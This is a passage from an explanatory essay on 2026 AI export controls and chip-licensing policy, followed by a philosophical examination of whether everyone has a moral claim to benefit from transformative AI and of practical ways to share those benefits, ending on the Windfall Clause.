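Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026. In November, Commerce chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). In another package, the software company Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will present these packages to foreign buyers. The consortia also get faster export licence reviews and referrals for government financing, but no guarantee of a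 licence or loan.

These companies have joined as sellers without having to name a buyer. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a particular deal, in which case they need to supply only the parts the customer wants.

The US Commerce Department described the American AI Exports Program in March as a way to export AI to allies, but its rules allow sales to any country where they would serve the US national interest. The rules favour markets where buyers might otherwise choose Chinese technology. In *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), the Berlin think tank GPPi expects much of the effort to go to countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya.

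Commerce put Brazil and Indonesia on its list of risky destinations within a day of naming the consortia. The two policies can work together, because the licence requirement exempts American companies. A Brazilian bank can most easily get advanced computing power from an American-run data centre, which is what many of the consortia want to sell. This could prevent diversion, but it makes the bank more dependent on the United States. IFP, an American think tank, warns that countries such as Brazil and Indonesia have strong reasons to avoid committing to either Washington or Beijing, and may see an offer of long-term partnership as coercion.

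It is also unclear how much the programme adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that it will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. GPPi raises the same possibility and adds that, without a fixed scoring system, officials could favour their friends. It also suggests that Washington might allow access to restricted chips or models only if buyers get the rest of the system from American companies.

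A separate agreement with Qatar shows what a favoured buyer can get. On November 23, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028. Qatar's national AI company may receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Qatar accepted checks on customers and on physical and remote access. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) also mentions an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including Qatari investment in the United States, and a $2.4 billion American trade surplus with Qatar.

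### European banks and a Chinese request

Companies made some of these decisions themselves. Within hours of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in financial executives to warn them about it. Several of the largest American banks began testing the model at the officials' urging. Some European banks had no access, and Mistral responded by starting to develop its own model for them.

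Not all European officials objected, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access. Canada's AI minister did too. Their position makes sense if they worried more about attackers than about American banks having an advantage. But a bank in Frankfurt faced the same attackers as one in New York and had less help preparing for them. Anthropic narrowed this gap in June when it expanded access to include the EU's cybersecurity agency.

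At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused outright. US officials thought the Chinese government had almost certainly approved the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that it knew nothing of the request and that the government had no part in it. Anthropic made its decision two months before the US Commerce Department restricted foreign use of the company's models.

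### Chinese limits on Chinese models

China has also considered restrictions. In the summer of 2026, according to an essay in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, its commerce ministry reportedly met large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. Officials also wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups, and they told the developer Moonshot to get approval before taking foreign venture capital. Legal scholars had earlier discussed a law that would let the government confine the most advanced systems to China or keep them from the public.

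These were reported plans, and Chinese developers have continued to release strong open models. If Beijing did stop new releases, foreign users could keep the weights they had downloaded but would fall further behind each year. A country that relies on Chinese open models as insurance against an American cut-off would then have to worry about both suppliers.

The *Business Standard* essay asks whether such restrictions protect security or domestic industry, noting that governments have often used security as an excuse for protecting their own companies. But China has used cheap models to extend its economic influence and would lose some of that influence by withholding them, which makes a genuine security concern more believable.

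### How other governments responded

Allied governments have mostly tried to stay close to Washington. Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, in June 2026, the same month that the US Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5. GPPi reports growing urgency in Europe about digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country depends on. It advises European governments to decide which parts of AI to build themselves and where to accept dependence, because they can't realistically do without American suppliers altogether.

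Singapore offered to help enforce the November rule. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said US officials could check how companies in Singapore use their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also disputed the impression that Singapore absorbs huge numbers of chips. Nvidia had booked 22% of its worldwide chip revenue there, but only 1% of the chips were in use in the country, and he said most of the rest were sent elsewhere without entering Singapore. His explanation answers the charge that Singapore's own data centres hoard chips, but it doesn't resolve the worry about where the other chips went.

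Singapore is asking for "trusted access" for its companies, according to *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* in The Business Times. If it succeeds, a Singaporean company with good controls might get chips on terms closer to those American companies get.

Malaysia also promised to comply and to tell its data centres not to serve the blacklisted companies. It has a lot to lose, since data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst-case estimate by the bank CIMB that the rule could lower Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. That would be small compared with the 5.5% growth Malaysia recorded in the third quarter of 2026, but CIMB assumes that the disruption lasts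 only six months.

### Alliance, diversion or commercial interest

The table compares the treatment of seven countries. It covers only licences that depend on the destination, so it leaves out the separate limit on renting to Chinese companies, which applies everywhere outside the United States.

| Country | Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Advanced chips in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | No limit | No licence |
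| Poland | Quota | No licence |
| Thailand | Quota | Licence, except for American companies |
| Singapore | Quota | Licence, except for American companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Quota | Licence, usually with approval presumed; none for approved companies |
| Qatar | Quota | Licence, with up to 300,000 chips promised |
| China | Refusal presumed | Licence, with some chips reviewed case by case |

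Alliances with the United States explain part of this, since France and Poland face the fewest obstacles. But Thailand and Brazil also have defence treaties with the United States, and they now need licences. Singapore was a founding partner of Pax Silica, yet its companies face stricter terms than the Emirates, which joined later. Israel was also a founding partner. According to Holland & Knight, another part of the November rule requires Israeli chip designers to get individual approval before foreign factories can freely hand over certain advanced chips.

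The risk of diversion is a better explanation for the five new countries. Chinese companies were renting chips in Southeast Asia, and the Megaspeed investigation gave officials a reason to suspect smuggling. The limit on rentals also passes the test of cost that *Business Standard* applies to China, because American cloud companies lose Chinese customers abroad and Nvidia loses some sales. The government would be unlikely to choose such a limit if it only wanted to help these companies.

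Commercial interest explains more than security does about who gets generous terms. Officials can inspect and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, so there is a security case for exempting American operators in Singapore. But the exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors, including honest ones. Security doesn't explain why an export package needs 51% American hardware, or why France's leading AI company isn't allowed to supply the models for Germany. Qatar's promised investment doesn't protect its data centres from theft either.

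Fear of diversion to China probably determined which countries the United States distrusted, and commercial interests then shaped the ways around its restrictions. For a country that is not among the closest US allies, hosting American data centres now seems to matter more than an old defence treaty.

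## Whether everyone has a claim to benefit

In 2026 companies and governments decided whom to trust with powerful AI and how much to charge for it. People they turned away, and people who couldn't pay, may still have a moral claim to some of what the technology produces. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim is that everyone has a moral claim of this kind.

### What the Central Claim asserts

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that the benefits of advanced technology "belong to the world." They mean that everyone is entitled to some material benefit from it, including people who did not directly help build it.

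A material benefit is something a person receives, such as medical treatment, a useful service or money, rather than just an opportunity. A farmer in Chad who has no electricity may be free to open an account with an AI company, but she gains nothing from that freedom.

The claim covers only technologies that change many parts of life and can do enormous good, so it might not apply to AI if AI fell short of this. The claim also leaves open who should govern the technology. "Belong to the world" doesn't mean the farmer owns a share of OpenAI or can demand a copy of its weights.

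The case for the claim is *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts but other reasons can outweigh it. Both philosophers work at Google DeepMind, one of the developers that would have to act on the claim, though they speak only for themselves. They don't think any one of their five arguments proves it. Some are powerful but don't cover everyone, and those that do depend on more disputed premises.

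### The right to science in international law

The claim has some support in law. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits." Latin American delegates championed the clause because they thought poor countries needed access to science to develop. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped write the declaration, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind. The same article protects the moral and material interests of people who make discoveries, so the drafters evidently thought inventors could earn a reward while everyone else benefited.

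Unlike the declaration, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is a treaty. In Article 15, states recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains how it reads the article in *General comment No. 25* (2020). The committee counts both knowledge and material results, such as vaccines and fertilisers, as benefits. Under its reading, states must prioritise access to the applications people need for their health and other basic rights. They should also share benefits with poorer countries and regulate the multinational companies they control, even when those companies act abroad.

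These duties fall on states, so a patient in Malawi could not use the covenant to sue OpenAI for access to a model. The committee's interpretations are influential but, unlike the treaty, don't bind governments. The United States, where the developers of the strongest models are based, signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it.

The law goes further than the Central Claim in one respect, because the UN Committee reads the right to science as including a right to take part in decisions about science's direction. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat participation separately.

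### Human rights and essential goods

The argument from human rights has four premises.

1. Everyone has a right to the essentials of a minimally decent life, such as food, shelter, health care and education.
2. Many people don't have these essentials.
3. Advanced technology is necessary to provide them, or is the best feasible way to do so.
4. If the government with the main responsibility fails, the duty passes to others who can help.

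If these are true, whoever controls the technology has a duty to let people in need benefit from it.

The third premise is the hardest to establish for AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that most present uses of AI aren't necessary for anyone's human rights, though it can help predict floods and organise emergency relief. They therefore rely on a looser test, which is whether AI is the best feasible way to fulfil those rights. Mobile phones have improved incomes, education and public health in poor countries without the conditions and distortions that often come with foreign aid, and AI might do the same. What counts as essential can also change. A hospital without antibiotics would be inadequate today, though every hospital lacked them in 1900. If AI makes expert diagnosis cheap, people may come to have a right to it.

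This argument supports a claim to AI only for people whose basic needs are unmet. Once a person has enough food, health care and schooling, the argument gives her no further claim, however rich AI's owners become.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argues that needing something is not enough to entitle a person to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he writes that a right to life is not a right to whatever a person needs to live, because other people may already have rights over those things. On this view, a sick man's need for a drug doesn't show that the chemist must give it to him.

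The usual reply is that an urgent enough need overrides the owner's right to exclude others, for example during an epidemic. Nozick agrees about some extreme cases, such as that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor to leave. But he explains this by limits built into property rights, and he thinks those limits almost never apply in a market economy.

It is also unclear why the duty should fall on a company such as Anthropic when rich governments could act. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two answers. If human rights duties belong first to states, they extend to whoever is most able to help when states fail. If they belong to everyone, a company must do its fair share but can choose how, and it may have to do more when others do nothing. A developer has some duty on either view, but how much is left open.

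### Doing a lot of good at little cost

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue from beneficence, the duty to do good. They start from a principle that people with quite different moral views can accept. If someone can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, she ought to do it. Developers of advanced technology can often do this by spreading its benefits, so it would be wrong for them not to.

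A more demanding version requires everyone to always do whatever has the best results overall. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid relying on it because critics object that it is too demanding and allows some people to be sacrificed for others.

The argument applies to every kind of benefit, however well off people already are. It would still support sharing AI in a world without poverty, as long as sharing did people a lot of good.

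But building AI is extremely expensive, as Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments shows. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged against the good it does, and that the cost of sharing is small compared with the potential gains. But suppose a developer could create $5 trillion of benefits for the world by giving up $50 billion. The cost is only 1% of the gain, but it might bankrupt the company. If cost matters only in comparison with the gain, a large enough gain can justify any sacrifice, and the modest principle becomes almost as demanding as the one they set aside. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters, and that the question needs more work.

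A better reply is to separate the cost of building a model from the cost of sharing it. At the price Epoch AI found for GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.0004 per question, answering a billion hard science questions would cost $400,000, a small expense for a large developer. Sharing the newest model costs more because it uses scarce chips that could serve paying customers. The argument for sharing is therefore strong for last year's models and weaker for the best current one.

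Some critics accept that sharing would be good but deny that it is a duty. Nozick's later work suggests a position in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he came to see ethics as having several layers and held that a society may enforce only respect for negative rights (rights against interference). A libertarian could therefore think that a developer behaves badly when it withholds help that would cost it little, and still oppose a law forcing it to help. The Central Claim is about what people morally owe each other, so this objection may not defeat it, but anyone who wants to enforce it through taxes needs a further argument.

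### The lottery of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Many people think it unfair when some are worse off than others through no fault of their own, and some philosophers conclude that the lucky have a responsibility to make the outcome fairer. Access to technologies such as electricity strongly affects how rich a country becomes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that people who control the next such technology should use it to narrow the gap.

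They point out that this argument doesn't depend on who caused global inequality, and that it applies whenever people's prospects differ through luck. But because it rests on unfair disadvantage, it gives claims only to the disadvantaged, so a Norwegian born into a rich family has no claim under it. It also supports aiming help at people with the worst prospects rather than giving everyone the same thing. A free AI tutor for every child, for example, could widen the gap if children with good schools and fast connections learned more from it.

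Nozick tests the idea with ten Robinson Crusoes, each of whom has worked alone on his own island for two years. They discover each other by radio and find that they can ship goods between islands. The one with least, who might even be starving, asks the others for a share because his island was naturally the poorest. Nozick suggests that this man has no claim of justice, because each man is entitled to what he produced by himself.

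Many readers will feel that the others should send the starving man some food. Still, the example isolates the disputed premise that bad luck alone creates a duty of justice for people who had nothing to do with it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh partly stand by their intuition about fairness. They also argue that duties of justice can have more than one source, and that people today, unlike the Crusoes, are connected through a world economy. A reader who sides with Nozick about the islands will need those other arguments to be persuaded.

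Another objection is that money might reduce inequality better than technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that rich countries aren't making the necessary transfers, and that technology shapes people's opportunities for decades. These are good reasons for developers to do something, but under the Central Claim a developer could also do its part by giving away money.

### The shared stock of knowledge

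AI developers did not invent most of what goes into their models. The models rely on mathematics that dates back to Leibniz and Boole, research from public universities, and text that millions of people wrote for other reasons. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base two arguments on this, one about the debt to past generations and one about people who contribute today.

The argument about past generations is based on the idea that science is a shared practice in which people who take from the common stock of knowledge should add to it. AI developers take from it on an industrial scale and make money from what they build, so they should give something back. The traditional way is to publish their research. If publication would be dangerous, or isn't enough, they can provide useful services or pay for the health and education of people who may contribute later.

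Nozick argues that people don't incur debts in this way. In his example, your 364 adult neighbours set up a public address system and assign each person, including you, one day a year to play records and tell stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to take it, because other people can't create an obligation for you by starting a programme you never agreed to. He also imagines someone who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. He concludes that people benefit from the work of countless earlier generations without incurring "a general floating debt" that society can collect.

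Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers deliberately collect public knowledge and profit from it, so they aren't passive listeners. They also read Nozick as arguing only against debts that others may enforce. But Nozick denies that the neighbour owes a day at all, whether or not others may enforce it, and he doubts that someone who chooses to turn on a radio has to help run the station.

The size of the benefit is a better answer to Nozick. The listener in his example would rather have neither the broadcasts nor the duty to help run them. An AI developer could hardly say the same about mathematics and computer science, because it would have no business without them. Nozick accepts that a principle of fairness should at least require the benefits to outweigh the burden of contributing, and a developer clearly meets that condition. He still thinks any workable principle would be too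 complicated to justify forcing people to contribute. The developer's debt therefore seems real but vague, and it isn't obvious that it is owed to everyone now alive.

The second argument does identify people who are owed a benefit. Its premise is that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back from it, with more for those who contributed more. Contributors to AI include the miners who dig up the minerals in chips, the teachers who train engineers, and the taxpayers who fund roads and power grids.

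One objection is that the people who contributed to AI have already been paid. Nozick compares each worker in a chain of voluntary exchanges to a miniature firm, and asks why the resulting distribution would not already be just. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that wages and taxes repay everyone fairly. Their doubt is plausible for a miner with no other job to go to, but it supports only her claim to better pay, not a claim by everyone to benefit from AI.

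A fisherman on a remote island and a newborn baby may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody can trace who contributed what, so the best practical course is to let everyone benefit. This is a sensible way to avoid leaving out contributors by mistake, but it doesn't show that the baby contributed. For people like her, the two appeal to the work of past generations or to an older idea about the earth.

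### Common ownership of the earth

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that the uncultivated earth is the common property of the human race, so landowners owe everyone else compensation. He proposed paying each person a lump sum at 21 and a yearly pension from 50. Some modern philosophers similarly propose a global trust that would collect payments for the use of natural resources.

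Catholic social teaching has long held that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, and has also defended private property. Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching). He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and industrial capitalism, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the new encyclical for both the dignity that underlies human rights and the tradition of common ownership.

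If everyone owns the earth's resources, the fisherman and the baby have a claim whether or not they contributed to anything. But the claim may be small. Suppose $2 of every $100 a developer spends pays for raw minerals. A fair return on those minerals would be a tiny part of what the developer earns from AI, because most of the AI's value comes from knowledge and work.

Nozick would limit the claim further. Some argue that society should guarantee everyone a minimum income because civilisation took away people's freedom to live off the land. He replies that society owes compensation only to those, if any, whom civilisation has left worse off overall.

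### The rules of the world economy

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's last argument is about the rules people live under. Within a country, principles of justice apply to the main institutions because people cooperate under them, can't easily avoid them, and face penalties for breaking their rules. The world economy has the same features, so its rules should also be just, but they don't seem to be. About 650 million people go hungry, and 150 million children are stunted. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries, and international practice lets whoever controls a country sell its oil and minerals. People who take part in an unjust system share responsibility for repairing it, especially if they benefit from it and have the power to help. AI developers depend on worldwide supply chains, and their technology could affect how fast poor countries grow.

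The argument covers nearly everyone, because nearly everyone lives under these rules. How long the claim to benefit lasts depends on what justice requires. If justice requires only that nobody falls below a decent minimum, the claim ends once everyone reaches that minimum. If inequalities must work to the advantage of the worst off, as John Rawls proposed for a single society, the claim could last much longer.

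Rawls didn't extend that principle to the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* he accepted a duty to help poor societies build decent institutions, but the duty ends once they have them. Thomas Nagel gave a reason for stopping at the border in his 2005 article *The Problem of Global Justice*. He argued that a state has to justify large inequalities to its citizens because it forces them to obey laws that it makes in their name. International bodies such as the World Trade Organization rest on bargains between governments and have no such relationship with individuals. On Nagel's view, people in rich countries owe foreigners humanitarian help but not a fair share of the world's wealth.

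Even Nagel's view supports part of the Central Claim, because he accepts a duty of minimal concern for people who face starvation or early death from easily preventable diseases. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that other philosophers defend principles of global justice that are weaker than domestic ones but more demanding than Nagel's, and that the world economy does not meet even these. This reply is convincing for the poorest people, but less so for someone in a middle-income country who has enough to live on and wants a share of AI's profits.

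People could have a stronger claim to benefit from AI if it harms them. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that automation may reverse the gains that developing countries have made from world trade. If AI replaces the workers at a call centre in Manila, they can complain that it has taken away their livelihoods, which is a stronger complaint than missing out on its benefits.

### Whether the arguments reach everyone

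One way to test the word "everyone" is to apply each argument to three people in very different circumstances.

| Argument | Malaria patient in Malawi living on $2 a day | Teacher in Poland | Wealthy heir in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Yes | Only if a basic need goes unmet | No |
| Beneficence | Yes, strongly | Yes | Weakly |
| Lottery of birth | Yes | Yes, but less | No |
| Shared knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
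| World economy | Yes | Depends on the theory of justice | Probably not |

All five arguments support the patient's claim, so a critic would have to defeat every one of them to deny it. The heir's claim depends mostly on the argument from shared knowledge, which faces some of the hardest objections. The Central Claim is therefore much more secure for poor people than for everyone. This may not matter much in practice, because the heir can buy whatever AI he wants.

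### Property, effort and reward

A developer might accept that these people need help and still insist that the model is its property. Nozick describes a medical researcher who makes an effective new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick thinks the researcher wrongs nobody, because other people can still get the same chemicals and would not have had the drug without his work.

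Nozick contrasts him with the owner of the only water hole in a desert, who may not charge whatever he likes. Nozick borrows John Locke's condition that owning something must not leave others worse off than if nobody had taken it. The condition applies even if the owner did nothing wrong and the other water holes dried up.

AI resembles the drug in some ways and the water hole in others. Training a model on public text leaves the text there for everyone else, but a developer that buys up chips and electricity leaves less for others. Nozick would not object to higher chip prices, because he thought only something close to a catastrophe would violate the condition. Transformative AI could conceivably cause one. If a single company's AI replaced nearly all paid work, people who used to earn their living might depend on that company as travellers depend on the last water hole. Nozick believed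 that free markets would not lead to such a situation, but he was writing in 1974 and didn't have transformative AI in mind.

He also argued that someone who invents the same thing independently should be free to use and sell it, and that a patent should last only about as long as another inventor would have needed to come up with it. Under this rule, a patent on the leading models of 2026 might last a few months, since competitors were that close behind. Rivals could then build their own models, but the rule wouldn't require a developer to share the one it has.

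Gabriel and Kasirzadeh question the idea that inventing something gives the inventor complete control over it. A property right obliges everyone else to keep away, and it is hard to explain how one person's work can create that obligation, especially if others helped or have claims of their own.

They do accept that inventors deserve a reward for their effort and skill, but luck complicates this. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin partly because mould got into a dish. A developer may also beat its rivals by only a few weeks. If its effort and risk entitle it to $20 billion and it earns $100 billion, its hard work doesn't explain why it should keep the other $80 billion.

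There may still be a practical reason to let the developer keep much of the rest. Investors will fund the next model only if they expect a return, so taking too much from this one could leave everyone with less to share later. This argument is about how much to take, and it depends more on evidence about incentives than on what the developer deserves.

### A government's duties to its own citizens

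Citizens pay their government's taxes and obey its laws, and most people think the government should look after them first. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that, on one common account of human rights, each state's first duty is to the people within its borders. A US government that shared American AI with the world before American hospitals could use it would need to justify that choice to its citizens.

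A government can put its citizens first and still give some weight to foreigners. Suppose officials have spare compute that could prevent either one death at home or 20 deaths abroad. If they give a citizen's life five times as much weight as a foreigner's, they should still use the compute abroad. They would need to give a citizen's life more than 20 times as much weight to justify keeping the compute at home.

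A government's loyalty to its own citizens often doesn't conflict with sharing the benefits of AI abroad. If an AI system designs a new malaria drug, a factory in India can make it without leaving Americans with less. National loyalty gives the US government no reason to withhold the formula, unless it wants to protect an American company's profits. The two do conflict when chips are scarce, or when access to a model would help a hostile army. A government's duty to defend its citizens is a good reason to keep a dangerous model from that army, but not to deny the malaria drug to people living under the army's control.

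### What the claim rules out and permits

The Central Claim rules out a developer or country keeping all the gains from transformative AI for itself, as the Chamberlens tried to do with their forceps. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider any arrangement that ignores everyone else's claims unjust unless someone can justify it.

The claim allows developers to make a profit, people who contribute more to receive more, and governments to restrict dangerous uses. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that markets have already spread some consumer versions of AI widely, but doubt that markets alone can do enough for a technology as important as transformative AI.

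The claim also affects what developers build. A free model that works badly in Hausa is of little use to someone who speaks only Hausa, so developers should design some applications with and for people the market has neglected.

How much each person should get is much less clear. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that everyone is owed "something significant", and that the amount depends on people's needs, the size of the gains, who contributed, and what governments are already doing. Because they offer no formula for the amount, a developer that gave everyone a few free questions a month could claim to have met its duty, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would probably disagree.

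### A system that cures diseases and can design weapons

Suppose a developer builds a system that can design treatments for most infectious diseases, but the same skills let it design a virus that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. Under the Central Claim, everyone has a claim to benefit from the treatments, but it doesn't follow that everyone should be able to use the system.

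Suppose the treatments save 500,000 lives a year even if only the developer can use the system. Opening it to everyone would save another 20,000 a year, because outside researchers would find treatments the developer missed. But it would also create some chance each year that a user releases a virus that kills ten million people. If that chance is above 0.2%, open access causes more deaths than it prevents on average. Nobody could measure such a small probability with confidence. The UN Committee endorses a precautionary principle for such cases, under which governments should act to avoid serious and irreversible harm even without scientific certainty.

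The developer could therefore keep the system restricted and share what it produces, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recommend. This works as long as the results are safer to share than the system. A finished pill is safe to share, but a detailed account of how a virus evades the immune system might not be, even if vaccine makers need it.

Restricting access can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. The UN Committee notes that private companies tend to neglect diseases that mainly affect the poor, because treating them isn't profitable. A biologist in Nairobi who can't use the system to study sleeping sickness depends on its developer to take an interest in the disease. If safety requires limiting the system to a few users, someone has to make sure that they also use it for patients who can't pay.

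Under the covenant, limits on the right to science must be set out in law, serve the general welfare and be no more restrictive than necessary. A rule that let the biologist use the system once her laboratory passed a security check would meet this standard better than one that barred all Kenyans. The American framework of 2026 would have trouble meeting even the first condition, because it is unpublished. A developer that restricts the system because of the virus can't use that danger to justify charging more for the treatments than people can afford.

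### A system priced beyond the reach of a billion people

Suppose a company sells an AI health adviser worldwide for $60 a year. It turns nobody away, but a billion people can't afford it. They have the opportunity to benefit but receive nothing, so the company has not satisfied the Central Claim for them.

A claim to benefit from AI might be satisfied even if people don't buy access themselves. A village clinic could buy one subscription and use it for all its patients, or a government could pay for everyone. People don't need their own accounts as long as they get better care.

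If nobody steps in, what the company should do depends on the cost. Suppose it makes $50 billion a year in profit and spends $2 a year to serve each user. Serving the billion people for free would cost $2 billion, or 4% of its profit. Even a modest principle of beneficence seems to require that, or at least a much lower price for poor users. If each person cost $60 to serve, the company would need $60 billion, more than its entire profit. Governments would then have to take on most of the duty.

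Whether everyone has a claim to benefit also depends on what the system does. The argument from human rights applies to a health adviser but not to a program that designs logos. Prices for a given level of AI performance have been falling quickly, so a shopkeeper can wait two years for a cheap logo designer, but a child with malaria needs a diagnosis right away.

The UN Committee says states must prevent unreasonable prices for essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks from undermining people's rights. For medicines, it recommends compulsory licences, which let another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's permission. This works because a competent chemist can usually copy the drug. A hosted AI model is harder to copy because its weights are secret and often held in another country. A government that wanted its poorest citizens to have the health adviser could not simply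 license a local firm to make it, and would need another way to get them the benefits.

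## Ways to share the benefits beyond selling access

A government that can't license a local copy of an AI health adviser can still help its poorest citizens by asking the developer for a lower price, running an open model on its own machines, or getting a share of the developer's profits and spending it on nurses. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as work to help people around the world gain from AI, and gain sooner. The giver doesn't have to be generous, so a US government loan that helps Ghana buy American AI counts even though an American company profits from the sale.

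### What to share, and why

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing by what the recipient gets:

- the means to build AI, such as compute, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train models
- access to finished systems, through an app, an API or downloadable weights
- money, from companies' profits or from taxes.

Some supporters of benefit sharing want faster growth and less poverty in poor countries. Others want countries to have technological self-determination, the ability to build, adopt and regulate technology to suit their own people. Governments of countries with leading AI companies may want new markets and diplomatic support, or may offer access in return for promises about safety.

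Money probably reduces poverty the most, because a family can spend it on whatever it needs. Sharing the means to build AI does more for a country's self-determination, but it helps local engineers and companies first and everyone else later. Sharing access suits a government that wants influence, since customers who build on its companies' models tend to keep using them. These aims can conflict. If Kenya's tax office ran on a free American model, Kenyans might get better service, but the US government could more easily pressure Kenya's.

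### Compute, people and data

Countries could share compute by building a common pool, much as European states share the particle accelerators at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Donors could also pay for developers in poor countries to rent time on existing machines, and adjust the amount as needs change. The US, the UK and the EU have funded public computing, mostly for their own researchers.

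Dennis and colleagues warn that one resource is often of little use without the others. A university with 1,000 donated chips also needs reliable electricity, good data and people who can train a model. People are the hardest of these to keep. Reportedly, only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, so a donor that pays for courses there may help employers abroad instead. Research grants and well-paid local jobs would make the training more useful to India.

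Sharing language data is cheaper than training people, who may emigrate. The Canadian developer Cohere ran a project called Aya that collected data in dozens of languages that AI developers had neglected, and made it public. Any developer can use this data, including the large American companies, so speakers of these languages may benefit even if their countries never train a model.

Helping a country make its own advanced chips is much less promising. A few companies dominate the industry, and a newcomer needs enormous capital and years of experience. Packaging chips or running data centres is more realistic.

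### Cheaper access

In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, more than a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Developers can charge less in poor countries, as long as customers in rich ones can't easily disguise where they are. Governments or charities can also pay part of the price. Gavi, an international partnership, already does this for vaccines in poorer countries.

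Public money for access to AI has so far been modest. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export-credit bank approved almost $8 million of financing to help foreign buyers pay for American AI. In 2023, the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners promised about $100 million for AI projects in Africa. In 2024, the US announced another partnership, with $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. Those last two programmes together equal little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

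United Nations agencies promote AI for health and development, and UN members have agreed to hold a global dialogue on governing AI. But in early 2025 a large international fund for sharing AI's gains was still a proposal, and Dennis and colleagues found no existing programme big or inclusive enough to count as a worldwide scheme.

Even a free AI service requires an internet connection, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study there found that 47% of city residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Women were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. A donor that wants to reach a farmer's wife in rural Chad may therefore do better to pay for a phone mast than for AI subscriptions, and the mast would be useful even if AI proved disappointing.

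Subsidies may be unnecessary where falling prices are already spreading AI quickly. They help most when the need is urgent, as with medical advice, or when the users will never be profitable customers.

### When sharing spreads danger

Sharing compute or a powerful general model gives more people and governments the means to attack computers, design weapons or spy on their own citizens. The harm may also fall on countries that gained nothing from the sharing. A poor country with few laboratories and hospital beds would probably suffer more from an engineered virus than the country that built the model.

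Sharing the means to build AI can also intensify competition. A country three years behind the leader may decide that it can't win and concentrate on using AI rather than building it. If the leader gives it enough chips and training methods to cut the gap to six months, it may decide to race, and both countries may then skimp on safety. But a country has less reason to race if it trusts the leader to share the proceeds of AI.

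Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk projects, such as internet infrastructure and narrow applications for farming, health or public services. For example, a tool that recognises cassava disease from a photograph is of little use for planning an attack. Cloud providers can also check what people do with donated compute, although close monitoring limits the independence the donation is supposed to support.

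Some security tools may be worth sharing even with rivals. The US gives other governments, including China's, data about objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. Software that finds early signs of an epidemic might also be worth sharing, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to others.

### The Windfall Clause

Sharing money carries less risk of misuse than sharing a powerful model. The best-known plan for doing so is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) describes these as profits so large that a company could earn them only through a fundamental breakthrough in AI.

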